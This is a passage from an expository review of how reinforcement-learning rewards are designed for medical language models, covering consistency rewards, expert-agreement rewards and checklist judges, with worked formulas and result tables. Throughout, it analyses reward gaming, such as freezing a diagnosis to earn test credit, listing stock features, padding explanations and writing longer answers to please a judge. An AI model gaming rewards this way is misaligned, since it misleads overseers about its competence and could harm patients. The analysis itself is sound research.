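With five wrong answers and three right ones, "aortic dissection" can win only if the links among the right answers are more than twice as strong as those among the wrong ones. In the published settings, similar wording makes a link at most about 1.8 times as strong as completely different wording does, so similarity alone cannot be enough here.

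Confidence can determine which answers win. If the average log probability per token is 0.2 higher in the right answers, which makes each token about 22% more probable, the required ratio falls from 2 to 0.9. The three right answers then win even if their reasoning is slightly less alike. But if the wrong answers have this advantage, the required ratio rises to 4.5 and the right answers cannot win. Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that confidence fails as a guide when wrong answers are systematically overconfident. This may well happen with a common misdiagnosis, since a model trained on many descriptions of ordinary heart attacks can generate another with high confidence.

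Across seven models and six sets of questions, CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for the majority vote, so the simpler method already provides most of the gain. Each model was trained on the test questions without their answers. CoRE's advantage over the vote was larger on some of the harder mathematics problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions and the only test outside mathematics, CoRE beat the vote by 7.5 points with one model and lost to it by more than 4 with another. It is unknown whether CoRE would help with diagnosis.

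### Between similar patients

Two patients with nearly the same condition should usually receive similar risk estimates. *CURA*, the method for training clinical risk models whose penalty on confident mistakes was mentioned earlier, has a second term that encourages this. The term is a training loss rather than a reinforcement learning reward, because the model outputs a number instead of a written answer and training can adjust the weights directly without sampling.

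CURA first fine-tunes a language model on hospital notes and uses it to turn each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It then finds the *K* patients in the training data with the most similar embeddings and calculates $\bar{y}$, the share of them who had the event, such as death within seven days of leaving hospital. If $q$ is the patient's predicted risk, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{cohort}} = -w\,[\,\bar{y}\ln q + (1-\bar{y})\ln(1-q)\,], \qquad w = \lambda H(\bar{y})$$

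The part in brackets is the log score, with the neighbours' event rate in place of the patient's own outcome. $H$ measures how mixed the neighbours' outcomes are. It is 0 if they all had the same outcome and 1 if half of them had the event. The developer chooses $\lambda$.

Adding this loss to the ordinary one has the same effect as replacing the patient's outcome *y*, which is 1 or 0, with a softened label:

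$$t = \frac{y + w\bar{y}}{1+w}$$

If a patient died but only 40 of 200 neighbours did, then $\bar{y} = 0.2$ and $H = 0.72$. With $\lambda = 1$, the label would fall from 1 to 0.66. This is label smoothing in which the amount of smoothing depends on similar patients instead of being the same for everyone. It also resembles the pull toward the base rate in the previous section, except that each patient has their own base rate.

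The main tests used notes from one American hospital database. For death within seven days, the two added terms had the following effects.

| Training | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.852 | 0.032 |
| With the similar-patient term | 0.851 | 0.023 |
| With the penalty on confident mistakes | 0.892 | 0.019 |
| With both (CURA) | 0.892 | 0.015 |

CURA halved the Brier score, and its penalty on confident mistakes improved the ranking of patients. But only 0.88% of these patients died within seven days, so giving every patient a risk of 0.88% would produce a Brier score of 0.0087, which is better than CURA's. Predicting the average rate for every patient would also score better than CURA on all four other outcomes tested with this model. The ordinary loss gives extra weight to the rare outcome, which tends to inflate the predicted risks, and CURA may have corrected only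 part of that inflation. A hospital could use CURA's ranking but would need to recalibrate the risks.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the softened labels. CURA sets $\lambda$ to 0.01, so the label in the example above falls only from 1 to 0.994, and no label moves by as much as 0.01. This change seems too small to have cut the Brier score from 0.032 to 0.023. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 did not improve the full method, which then scored 0.016.

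Rewarding consistency can distort a patient's prediction when her neighbours are misleading. Suppose a similar method estimated heart attack risk from emergency notes, and a woman with nausea and an aching jaw had a true risk of 30%. Her nearest neighbours are mostly people with indigestion, and 2% of them had heart attacks. Averaged over many patients like her, the best-scoring prediction is $(p + w\bar{y})/(1+w)$, where $p$ is the true risk, $\bar{y}$ is the neighbours' heart attack rate and $w$ is the weight given to the neighbours. With a fixed weight of $w = 1$, her predicted risk would fall to 16%. CURA's weighting limits this error because it gives little weight to neighbours who nearly all had the same outcome. With $\lambda = 1$ her prediction would be 26.5%, and with CURA's actual setting it would hardly change from 30%.

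The weighting helps less when a low-risk patient has neighbours who often had the event. If a patient's true risk is 2% but half of their neighbours had the event, the weight is at its maximum, and with $\lambda = 1$ the predicted risk would be 26%. At high values of $\lambda$, the method would therefore be more prone to false alarms than to false reassurance.

A small $\lambda$ does not fix the deeper problem, which is the embedding. CURA uses the same embedding to make predictions and to find neighbours. If it does not distinguish the woman from patients with indigestion, the model will give her a low risk even without the similar-patient term. This form of consistency is safer than a vote among the model's own answers because the neighbours' outcomes are real, but her outcome may still differ from theirs.

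### Over time as evidence arrives

Doctors revise a diagnosis as test results come in, and a good revision should usually bring them closer to the truth. In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for ordering tests that did not lead it away from the right diagnosis. They turned 2,896 published case reports into simulated patients. The model sees the symptoms and physical examination, then can order one test per turn for up to eight turns, and states its leading diagnosis each turn. If the case report doesn't include a test, the simulator reports it as unavailable.

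To measure progress, they used PrimeKG, a large network of medical concepts, and counted the steps between the model's leading diagnosis and the correct one. A test earns credit only if it appears in the case report and the distance does not grow after the result arrives:

$$R_{\text{test}} = \frac{\text{credited tests}}{\text{tests ordered, documented or both}}$$

If a report documents six tests and the model orders two of them, the test reward is 2/6, or 0.33. If the model's diagnosis gets worse after one of the results, the reward falls to 0.17. A correct final diagnosis earns 1, and the test reward cannot exceed 0.4. Smaller terms reward a readable format and penalise repeated tests.

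Hsu and colleagues compared this with a simpler reward for ordering the documented tests, regardless of how the diagnosis changed afterwards. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model with each reward and tested both versions on MedR-Bench, an existing set of cases, and on 300 new rare-disease cases.

| Test reward | Accuracy, MedR-Bench | Accuracy, rare diseases | Diagnosis moved closer | Unchanged distance | Moved away |
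|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 64% | – | – | – |
| Documented tests | 75% | 73% | 34.7% | 50.1% | 15.2% |
| Documented tests that did no harm | 77% | 73% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 4.6% |

The share of tests followed by a worse diagnosis fell from 15.2% to 4.6%, mostly because the model left its diagnosis unchanged more often. The share followed by a better diagnosis did not rise. Accuracy barely changed, and the two-point gain on MedR-Bench is within the variation between runs.

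A model can easily earn this reward by naming one diagnosis at the start and never changing it. Its distance from the truth then stays the same, so every documented test it orders earns credit, even if the diagnosis is wrong. Only the separate reward for a correct final diagnosis discourages this. Hsu and colleagues credited tests that leave this distance unchanged because a model that is right from the beginning cannot get any closer, and rewarding only improvement could encourage a model to keep changing its diagnosis.

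The measure also relies on hindsight. Suppose the model suspects aortic dissection and orders a blood test for heart damage, which comes back positive. This makes a heart attack more likely, and switching to that diagnosis may be reasonable until a scan shows the torn aorta. The reward counts the switch as a mistake because it compares the diagnosis with the final answer rather than the evidence available at the time. Training against such switches could make a model respond too slowly to results that usually point to the correct diagnosis.

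Other versions of the reward failed more clearly. When Hsu and colleagues gave partial credit for diagnoses that resembled the right one, the model quickly settled on wrong diseases in the right organ system. Without a small bonus for varied output, it tended to order the same common test panels for every patient.

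## Rewarding agreement with expert reasoning

An expert-agreement reward compares the model's reasoning with something an expert wrote, chose or scored. This provides an outside standard, which a consistency reward lacks. Some developers have measured agreement by checking whether the model cites the same evidence as an expert, writes a similar explanation or follows a guideline. Others have used a second model to score the reasoning against criteria or a checklist. In most of these designs, another model makes the comparison, and the expert doesn't judge the reasoning directly.

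### Why not reward outcomes alone?

Outcome labels often give a model little to learn from. Many serious outcomes are rare, such as the deaths soon after discharge that CURA predicted. Other outcomes occur years later, and some patients are still alive when a study ends, so researchers know only that these patients survived at least that long. Outcomes are also noisy, since a patient can recover after a bad decision or die after a good one.

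Rewarding only the final answer also reinforces lucky guesses. In one dataset about medical scans, described below, the right answer to about 64% of the questions is "usually not appropriate". A model that always gives this answer gets the reward that often, and training reinforces whatever reasoning it wrote before the answer. This habit would be dangerous for a patient who needs a scan. Rewarding the reasoning could in principle correct it.

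Scoring the reasoning also has a practical benefit when all the sampled answers to a question are right. A correctness reward then gives Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) nothing to learn from, but a score for the reasoning can still favour the better explanations. In these cases, errors in that score can strongly affect what the model learns.

### Naming the same evidence

EAG-RL, the method with the bonus for extreme predictions on the correct side, also rewards a language model for citing the right evidence. The model reads a patient's test results and works through sub-questions, such as whether there are signs of sepsis. It ends with a risk of death and a list of important features. If $C$ is the model's list and $C_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's, the reward is

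$$R_{\text{att}} = \frac{|C \cap C_{\text{exp}}|}{|C \cup C_{\text{exp}}|}$$

Jaccard similarity is the number of features that both the model and the expert list, divided by the number that either lists. Suppose the expert highlights blood pressure, glucose, oxygen and heart rate. A model that lists only blood pressure and heart rate scores 2/4, or 0.5. If it adds temperature, its score falls to 2/5, or 0.4.

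Fang and colleagues use "expert" to mean a neural network trained on health records to predict the same outcomes, not a doctor. Their network, ConCare, highlights the features to which it assigns the largest internal weights, called attention, and no clinician chooses them. The reward therefore trains one model to cite the evidence that another model appears to use. ConCare can easily highlight features for any number of patients, but the reward is only as good as ConCare.

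The overlap reward first guided a search for good examples of reasoning, which the language model learned to imitate by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It was then combined with the score for the predicted risk to form the reward for reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues tested how much each part contributed to predicting deaths in two sets of hospital records, TJH and MIMIC-IV. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher when a model finds the patients who die without raising many false alarms.

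| Version | TJH AUROC | TJH AUPRC | MIMIC-IV AUROC | MIMIC-IV AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 83.6 | 77.6 | 69.3 | 17.9 |
| Full method | 87.7 | 83.0 | 77.2 | 24.0 |
| Without the overlap reward | 85.2 | 76.6 | 75.6 | 20.3 |
| Without adaptive clipping | 80.8 | 72.7 | 66.2 | 14.8 |

Removing the overlap reward lowered AUPRC, measured against outcome labels for held-out patients, by 6.3 points on TJH and 3.7 on MIMIC-IV. This suggests that the reward helped, but the evidence is not strong. When Fang and colleagues resampled the test patients, the standard deviation of each AUPRC was about 4 points on TJH and 6 to 7 on MIMIC-IV, and these figures don't include variation between training runs.

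The last row shows the results without adaptive clipping, a rule that allows larger updates when the model was uncertain about the clinical features it named. There, the model did worse than before reinforcement learning, even though the overlap reward was still in place. This reward therefore seems to help only under certain training conditions.

ConCare also performed poorly outside the hospital whose data it was trained on. After training on MIMIC-IV, it had an AUROC of 63.7 on TJH. The language model scored 81.7 on TJH before any training and 87.6 after training on MIMIC-IV with EAG-RL. It was probably able to surpass its "expert" because the other part of the reward compared its predictions with patients' actual outcomes, and this was the only part that could correct ConCare's mistakes.

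A model can raise its overlap score without examining the patient more carefully, by listing the same features every time. If ConCare highlights four features per patient and three of them are nearly always the same, a model that always lists just those three scores 0.75 for nearly every patient. Listing every available feature is less effective, scoring only 0.2 when four of 20 are highlighted. The score also depends only on the features the model lists, and the model could base its prediction on others.

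The formula penalises the model for a useful observation that ConCare missed. If the model names all four highlighted features and adds a fifth that explains why the patient is deteriorating, its overlap falls from 1 to 0.8. Adding the fifth feature raises the total reward only if it improves the risk prediction enough to outweigh that loss.

### Resembling the expert's explanation

A list of features leaves out how the evidence supports the conclusion. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025) instead compared a model's explanation with one based on an expert panel's reasoning. They used guidelines from the American College of Radiology, whose panels review the research on each type of scan for a given clinical situation. The panels rate the scan "usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" or "usually not appropriate", and explain why.

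The dataset had about 1,800 combinations of condition, clinical variant and procedure across 30 conditions. A language model, with human oversight, condensed each panel's explanation into short factual claims. Tziakouri and Menolascina then used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to give the panel's rating and explain it.

One version of the reward converts each sentence into an embedding, as CURA does with hospital notes, and measures how similar two embeddings are by their cosine. For each of the $N$ reference sentences, it finds the most similar sentence in the model's reasoning:

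$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{rating correct}] \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{\text{reference}}, e_j^{\text{model}}\right)$$

If a reference has three claims and their best matches score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.7. The model receives a reward of 0.7 if its rating is correct and 0 if it is wrong, however good its reasoning. A correct rating receives a smaller reward when the explanation differs from the panel's.

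Another version keeps a separate reward for the correct rating and adds a score between 0 and 1 from a small language model. The small model compares the explanation with the reference for shared concepts, logical consistency and use of evidence.

The table compares these rewards with simpler methods. Macro F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the three ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. The unseen conditions are four that did not appear in training.

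| Method | Macro F1, familiar conditions | Macro F1, unseen conditions | Overlap with expert concepts | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct rating | 33.5% | 31.0% | 37.9% | 1.0 |
| Same reward, with research abstracts | 45.6% | 40.5% | 61.2% | 1.2 |
| Abstracts and similarity reward | 51.6% | 44.5% | 65.5% | 1.3 |
| Abstracts and language-model judge | 52.7% | 46.6% | 65.4% | 1.8 |
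| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 36.7% | 43.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-405B, not fine-tuned | 47.0% | 51.7% | – | – |

Tziakouri and Menolascina report an 18-point improvement for the similarity reward, but their baseline did not receive the research abstracts. Over the model that did, the improvement is 6.0 points on familiar conditions and 4.0 on unseen ones. The reward from the judge improved on that model by 7.1 and 6.1 points, respectively. The difference between the two rewards was not statistically significant on the main test, and the similarity reward required much less computation.

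These gains suggest that rewarding the explanation can improve the answer, at least compared with training the same model without that reward. The similarity reward did less well against other methods. On the unseen conditions, it beat supervised fine-tuning by only 1.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning did slightly better on F1 weighted by how common each rating is (65.1% against 63.3%), and the much larger untrained model had the highest macro F1.

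The first baseline, the model trained only for correct ratings, was also weak. It had a macro F1 of 33.5% and a weighted F1 of 37.1%, while a program that always answered "usually not appropriate" would score about 26% and about 50%.

Giving the model the abstracts of studies that the panel had cited raised the overlap with expert concepts from 37.9% to 61.2%. The reasoning rewards added only about four more percentage points. Developers who want explanations that cite the same facts as the experts may gain more from supplying those facts than from rewarding agreement.

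The similarity formula also has a loophole. For each reference sentence, it counts only the best match in the model's explanation and ignores the rest, so adding a sentence can never lower the score. A model can therefore write many plausible statements about radiation, cost and diagnostic value, and get credit for any that match the panel's. The formula measures how much of the reference text the explanation covers, whether or not its claims form a sound argument.

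Sentence embeddings are also weak at detecting some clinically important errors. An embedding may place "CT is useful because it detects small fractures" close to "CT is not useful because it misses small fractures" because the two sentences share nearly all their subject matter. Tziakouri and Menolascina acknowledge that both the embeddings and the judge may overlook logical errors and clinical nuances. Requiring a correct rating reduces this problem, but a model can still give the right rating with a faulty explanation.

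The rating is also an expert label, so multiplying similarity by correctness measures how well the model agrees with the panel's conclusion and reasons, without measuring whether patients who had the recommended scan did better.

### Following a guideline

A guideline can supply a more precise target than a written explanation because it often specifies which facts determine the treatment. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) used guidelines in this way in *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* to train HCC-STAR, a 32-billion-parameter model for the most common type of liver cancer. The model uses a patient's record to assign a cancer stage, rank the possible treatments and predict survival.

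Training began with about 30,000 American cancer-registry cases. The registry had few clinical details, so a language model expanded its entries into realistic medical records using Chinese treatment guidelines and clinician-checked examples. Liver specialists rated the plausibility of 140 of these synthetic records at an average of 4.81 out of 5.

After supervised fine-tuning on such records, HCC-STAR went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

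$$R = R_{\text{process}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{treatment}} + R_{\text{survival}} + R_{\text{length}}$$

The process term is the share of nine facts that the model identifies correctly. These facts include the patient's general fitness, liver function, tumour size, spread to other organs and stage under three systems. If the model gets seven of the nine right, it earns 0.78. The format term checks that each required part of the response is present, and the length term penalises responses longer than a set limit.

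The treatment term rewards the model for ranking guideline-consistent treatments near the top. A suitable treatment in position *i* earns $1/\log_2(i+1)$, and the total is divided by the highest possible total. Suppose the guideline accepts surgery and ablation, which destroys the tumour without removing it. If the model ranks surgery first, a transplant second and ablation third, its score is

$$\frac{1 + 0 + 0.5}{1 + 0.63} = 0.92$$

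If the model ranks the transplant first, surgery second and ablation third, it scores 0.69. Swapping surgery and ablation would not change the score, because the formula distinguishes treatments only by whether they are on the accepted list.

The survival term rewards correct predictions of whether the patient survived one, three and five years, and gives more credit the closer the predicted number of months is to the real one. A prediction that is off by 12 months gets 37% of the credit for an exact one. HCC-STAR therefore learns treatment from expert labels and prognosis from what happened to patients. Cui and colleagues calculated separate updates for the treatment and survival rewards to keep them from interfering with each other.

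On 60 selected cases, HCC-STAR's first choice matched the specialists' consensus 79.2% of the time, compared with 63.3% for residents, 66.7% for attending physicians, and 70.0% for the best of the other language models. This shows that the model learned to choose treatments as senior specialists do, but not that its choices were better for patients than those of the attending physicians who disagreed.

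Three senior specialists also rated reasoning from HCC-STAR and two general models, without knowing which model had written it. HCC-STAR's biggest advantage was in completeness, which the raters judged with an eight-item checklist. Six of the items closely match facts that the process term rewarded, such as liver function and tumour burden. Cui and colleagues point out that the reward encourages the model to state exactly what the raters looked for. The result is still useful because doctors need those facts to check a recommendation, but it is weak evidence of how well the model uses them.

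A model could earn the full process reward by copying facts from the record and applying the staging rules, then choose a treatment from a memorised table. This might provide good care for most patients, but it would fail when a patient has an unusual problem the guideline does not mention, such as a tumour in a place where the standard operation is unsafe.

The survival results are better evidence because they do not depend on expert opinion. Among 4,190 patients from 12 Chinese hospitals, HCC-STAR correctly ordered 73.7% of comparable patient pairs by survival, compared with 66% to 68% for the staging systems and 70% to 73% for the other language models. Reinforcement learning also improved on supervised fine-tuning by this measure, especially at the outside hospitals. The survival term probably accounts for much of this improvement, but Cui and colleagues compared whole stages of training,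 so the contribution of guideline agreement is unknown.

Cui and colleagues also estimated how long patients would have lived if they had followed each set of recommendations. Median survival was 51 months with HCC-STAR, compared with 29 and 32 months under two guidelines. For patients who had received a different treatment from the one recommended, the analysis used the survival times of others who had received the recommended one. This can exaggerate the benefit of aggressive treatment. Surgeons tend to operate on fitter patients, so an algorithm that recommended surgery for everyone would be assessed mainly on the survival times of people healthy enough to have it. The researchers call the analysis hypothesis-generating and do not claim that the recommendations would extend life.

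### Psychiatrists' criteria in a reward model

Guidelines work best when a few measurable facts determine the decision. Psychiatric reasoning depends more on how a clinician interprets symptoms and history. Having psychiatrists score every answer during training would take too much of their time, so Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked five psychiatry experts to write the scoring criteria once in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*. A model called ClinRM then applied the criteria to every answer.

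ClinRM gives a response 2 points for handling each of five clinical tasks correctly: the cause of the illness, symptoms, examination findings, alternative diagnoses and treatment. A failure on any of them earns 0. It then adds 1 point or subtracts 1 for clarity, and does the same for organisation:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{5} s_j + s_{\text{clarity}} + s_{\text{organisation}}$$

The total score ranges from −2 to 12. Lin and colleagues gave clarity and organisation a smaller range so that clinical content would count for more. Content accounts for 10 of the 14 points between the lowest and highest scores, but good writing can still outweigh a clinical error. A response that gets all five clinical tasks right but is unclear and badly organised earns 10 − 2 = 8. A clear, well-organised response that gets only the treatment plan wrong earns 8 + 2 = 10, so training would favour the response with the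 wrong plan.

ClinRM was trained on 18,569 scored examples rather than on psychiatrists' ratings of individual answers. GPT-5 generated the examples from 4,474 psychiatry articles, writing questions, answers and variants aimed at particular criteria. Clinical experts checked a tenth of the examples and found 83% of those acceptable. ClinRM therefore applies a model's version of the psychiatrists' criteria, and about one in six of its training examples may be substandard.

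Lin and colleagues tested ClinRM on 521 pairs of responses to psychiatric questions. Each pair had one response from the original Qwen3-8B model and one from the same model after training with ClinRM. Three clinicians compared the responses without knowing which model had written which. The middle column of the table shows how often ClinRM chose the same response as the clinicians, leaving out pairs that either side considered a tie. The last column gives an estimate of how well a judge would have done by always choosing the trained model's response.

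| Criterion | ClinRM's agreement with clinicians | Always preferring the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and completeness | 71.7% of 205 pairs | about 69% |
| Clarity | 100% of 152 pairs | about 96% |
| Organisation | 97.2% of 72 pairs | about 95% |

The comparison with the last column is rough because those estimates come from the clinicians' average scores on all 521 pairs, not from their majority preferences. Even so, ClinRM's agreement on clinical content was only slightly higher than that of a judge that ignored the content. Its near-perfect agreement on clarity and organisation is also less impressive than it looks, because the clinicians nearly always preferred the trained model on those criteria. A better test would use pairs from models that were not trained with ClinRM.

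GRPO may improve style more effectively than substance if ClinRM scores style more reliably. When all the responses to a question get the same content score, only clarity and organisation determine the advantages. These advantages can be as large as those for a correct diagnosis, even though clarity matters much less.

The accuracy results are modestly encouraging. Lin and colleagues trained models of four sizes on 7,112 psychiatric questions and tested them on 1,737 harder ones, each of which at most eight of 13 existing models had answered correctly. Training with ClinRM gave the highest accuracy at every size. Accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 28.3% to 32.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Medical students averaged 30.9%.

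The more relevant comparison is with GRPO rewarded only for the correct option. Across the main diagnostic categories, ClinRM outperformed this method by 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 2.1 points, or about 35 questions, for the 8-billion-parameter model. Lin and colleagues report significance tests only against the original models, so it is uncertain how much the psychiatrists' criteria added to an ordinary correctness reward. ClinRM is also given the correct answer when it scores a response, so its reward partly measures correctness.

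The training changed far more answers than the net gain suggests. The correlation between the questions a model got right before and after training was close to zero. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this implies that training corrected about 400 wrong answers and made about 330 right ones wrong. Lin and colleagues interpret the low correlation as a sign that training substantially reorganised how the model responds. A model that had simply become better at reasoning would probably have kept more of its correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning preserved more of the original pattern, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.39.

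When training turned a right answer into a wrong one, clinicians' average score for clinical content fell by 1.88 points, but their scores for clarity and organisation rose by 0.38 and 0.25. The better writing could make the mistakes harder for a reader to notice.

In other cases the reward did improve the content, though less reliably than the style. When training corrected a wrong answer, the clinical score rose by 2.18 points on average, and it rose by 0.42 even when the answer was wrong both before and after training. Across the whole sample, clinicians found fewer clinical errors in 49% of the trained model's responses and more in 22%.

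Performance outside psychiatry hardly changed. The trained models scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons on general medical questions, usually by about a point or less. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 60.6% to 61.5% on one question set and from 74.37% to 74.44% on another. Training with ClinRM did not damage the larger models' general medical knowledge.

### Checklists based on what the doctors did next

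ClinRM applies the same criteria to every question. A checklist written for one patient can be more specific, for example by requiring a model to lower an antibiotic dose because the patient's kidneys are failing. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) produced such checklists automatically from records of hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV.

The method splits each admission at a chosen moment. The model in training receives only information from before that moment, such as test results and drugs already given. Another language model also receives what came afterwards, and writes a question that a doctor might face at that moment, a reference answer supported by later events, and a checklist for scoring other answers. The questions cover diagnosis, treatment, procedures and decisions under uncertainty.

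Each item on the checklist has a weight between −10 and +10. Positive weights reward useful content and negative ones penalise unsafe advice. A language-model judge decides which items apply to an answer, and the reward is

$$r = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\text{sum of the weights of all items that apply}}{\text{sum of all positive weights}}\right)$$

where clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose a checklist has useful items worth 10, 6 and 4 points and an unsafe one worth −8. An answer that includes the items worth 10 and 4 but also gives the unsafe advice earns (10 + 4 − 8)/20 = 0.3.

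This reward mostly records what the medical team did, although Nagar and colleagues describe it as grounded in outcomes. If the doctors transferred a patient out of intensive care the next morning, that transfer becomes evidence for the reference answer. The reward would be an outcome label in the stricter sense only if it measured whether the transfer helped. The reward still has an advantage over a fixed guideline or textbook explanation, because the team had examined the patient and responded to details that a general rule may leave out.

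The results on new admissions were as follows.

| Model | Checklist score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 78.0% |
| CLR-voyance-8B | 84.9% |
| GPT-5 | 77.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 66.7% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 2.7 points. The other 7.0 points came from merging, which combines the original model's weights with the changes made by training. Developers use merging to recover general abilities that specialised training has damaged. The final result therefore includes the effects of both merging and the checklist reward, and training with the reward had a fairly small direct effect.

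The test used new patients but the same scoring method as the training. It shows that the model learned to satisfy checklists for cases it had not seen, but not whether doctors would make better decisions with its help. Nagar and colleagues also report comparable or better performance on existing medical benchmarks, which is some evidence that the model learned more than how to get high scores from the judge.

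Writing more is the most obvious way to get a higher score from the judge. CLR-voyance's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. It scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-5 on completeness, 11.1 higher on accuracy and 4.1 higher on awareness of context, but 3.4 points lower on communication. Nagar and colleagues attribute the length to the reward, which they say encourages the model to list clinical steps exhaustively.

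An exhaustive list can help when a doctor might forget something, but the formula also rewards speculative suggestions. Suppose an extra recommendation has a 20% chance of matching an item worth 5 points and a 5% chance of triggering one worth −8. Including it adds an average of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 points before the division, even though it will usually match nothing. In practice, CLR-voyance triggered only 1.3% of the negative items and GPT-5 only 1.8%.

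Unlike HCC-STAR's reward, CLR-voyance's has no term for length. Adding one would discourage padding, but a strict limit could also lead the model to omit a useful warning. A checklist could instead penalise recommendations unsupported by the patient's record. The judge would then have to assess each suggestion, which is harder than finding the expected ones in a long answer.

Patient selection creates a different problem. Nagar and colleagues excluded admissions followed by another admission or death within two years, so that the later events would represent successful care. This removes many cases in which copying the team would teach a mistake, but also many of the patients whose outcomes could have revealed it. A patient who did well may also have recovered despite a poor decision, or might have recovered just as quickly under a different one. An answer that matched what the doctors did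 would still earn credit on the checklist, and one that proposed the better alternative could earn less.

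## How agreement rewards favour the conventional answer

An expert-agreement reward is higher when a model gives the conventional answer, the one most clinicians would give, whether or not it is correct. A model that has found a better answer may therefore score higher by giving the conventional one. Whether it does depends mainly on how heavily the reward weights agreement and on who supplied the labels for the correctness term.

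### How sure a model must be before disagreeing pays

Suppose a case has two possible answers and the model can tell which one the expert will choose. The reward is $w$ for matching the expert plus $1-w$ for being right, and the patient's outcome determines which answer is right. If the model thinks the expert is wrong with probability $P$, its average rewards are

$$\text{agreeing: } w + (1-w)(1-P) \qquad \text{disagreeing: } (1-w)P$$

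Disagreeing earns more only when

$$P > \frac{1}{2(1-w)}$$

| Weight on agreement | Disagreeing pays if the expert is wrong with a probability above | Extra errors just below that point, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55.6% | 11 |
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 25 |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 67 |
| 0.5 or more | never | up to 100 |

The last column shows how much accuracy the model loses by following the experts. Suppose the weight is 0.2 and experts are wrong about 62% of patients of a certain kind. The model gets the most reward by repeating the experts' answer, which is wrong for 62 of every 100 such patients, although the other answer would be wrong for only 38. The example weights from the start, 1 for correctness and 0.3 for agreement, correspond to $w = 0.23$ and a threshold of 65%.

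With more than two possible answers, disagreeing with the expert raises the expected reward if the model's most probable answer is more likely to be right than the expert's by over $w/(1-w)$. This threshold is 25 percentage points at $w = 0.2$. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50% to aortic dissection, 30% to heart attack and 20% to pulmonary embolism, and predicts with certainty that the expert will say heart attack. The difference is only 20 points, so the expected reward is higher for "heart attack" (0.44) than for "aortic dissection" (0.40), even though the model assigns aortic dissection a higher probability.

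The pull toward the conventional answer is weaker when the experts are hard to predict. If the model assigns a 70% probability to the expert saying heart attack and 30% to aortic dissection, "aortic dissection" has an expected reward of 0.46 and "heart attack" 0.38. An agreement reward therefore discourages dissent most when clinicians all agree, even if they are all wrong.

The threshold also assumes that training follows the average reward, which Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not quite do. Suppose $w = 0.4$ and, out of eight samples, four agree with the expert and four disagree. If the expert is wrong, each sample that agrees receives 0.4 and each that disagrees receives 0.6. If the expert is right, they receive 1 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages +1 and −1 in both cases, so over many similar patients the updates favour disagreeing once the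 experts are wrong more than half the time. The same holds for any weight below 0.5, but only if some samples are right. When all of them are wrong, agreement alone determines the advantages, as in the earlier example of the mistaken panel. Omitting the division, which is advisable when predicting chance outcomes, restores the higher threshold.

This analysis assumes that the correctness term uses outcome labels. If it also uses an expert label, agreeing earns $w + (1-w) = 1$ and disagreeing earns 0, whatever probability the model assigns to the expert being wrong. Setting $w$ to zero then changes nothing, because the correctness term also rewards agreement. If only some cases have expert labels, the effective weight on agreement lies between $w$ and 1. For example, with $w = 0.1$ and expert labels for 40% of cases, the effective weight is 0.46 if the model cannot distinguish those cases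 from the rest. Disagreeing then earns more on average only when the probability that the expert is wrong is above 93%.

### The infertility study

Agreement with experts can mean matching what a doctor recorded or producing an answer that doctors approve of. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, measured both and found that they diverged. They trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model on 8,201 records from one Chinese hospital. For each patient, the model had to explain its reasoning and give the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, the reproductive technique, the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries and the starting dose.

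They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the recorded decisions, accompanied by reasoning that a language model had written in the style of six cases curated by physicians. They then tried three ways of improving the SFT model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to prefer the recorded answer to its own. A prompting method added guideline text to each question. GRPO used the reward

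$$R = 0.3R_{\text{technique}} + 0.3R_{\text{regimen}} + 0.2R_{\text{type}} + 0.2R_{\text{dose}}$$

A dose within 25 units of the recorded one earned full credit, and a dose within 50 units earned half. Every term in the reward compared the model's decision with the physician's, and none depended on whether the patient became pregnant, so the model could never earn more by disagreeing with the record.

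| Method | Average accuracy | Technique | Drug regimen | Exact initial diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.7% | 73.8% | 63.7% | 16.1% |
| SFT with guideline prompts | 75.0% | 74.8% | 59.4% | 16.1% |
| DPO | 76.0% | 75.0% | 60.9% | 4.6% |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 76.5% | 62.4% | 20.3% |

GRPO had the best average across infertility type, technique and regimen, but it beat SFT by less than half a point. The gain came from the choice of technique. Accuracy on the regimen fell slightly, although the reward weighted the two equally.

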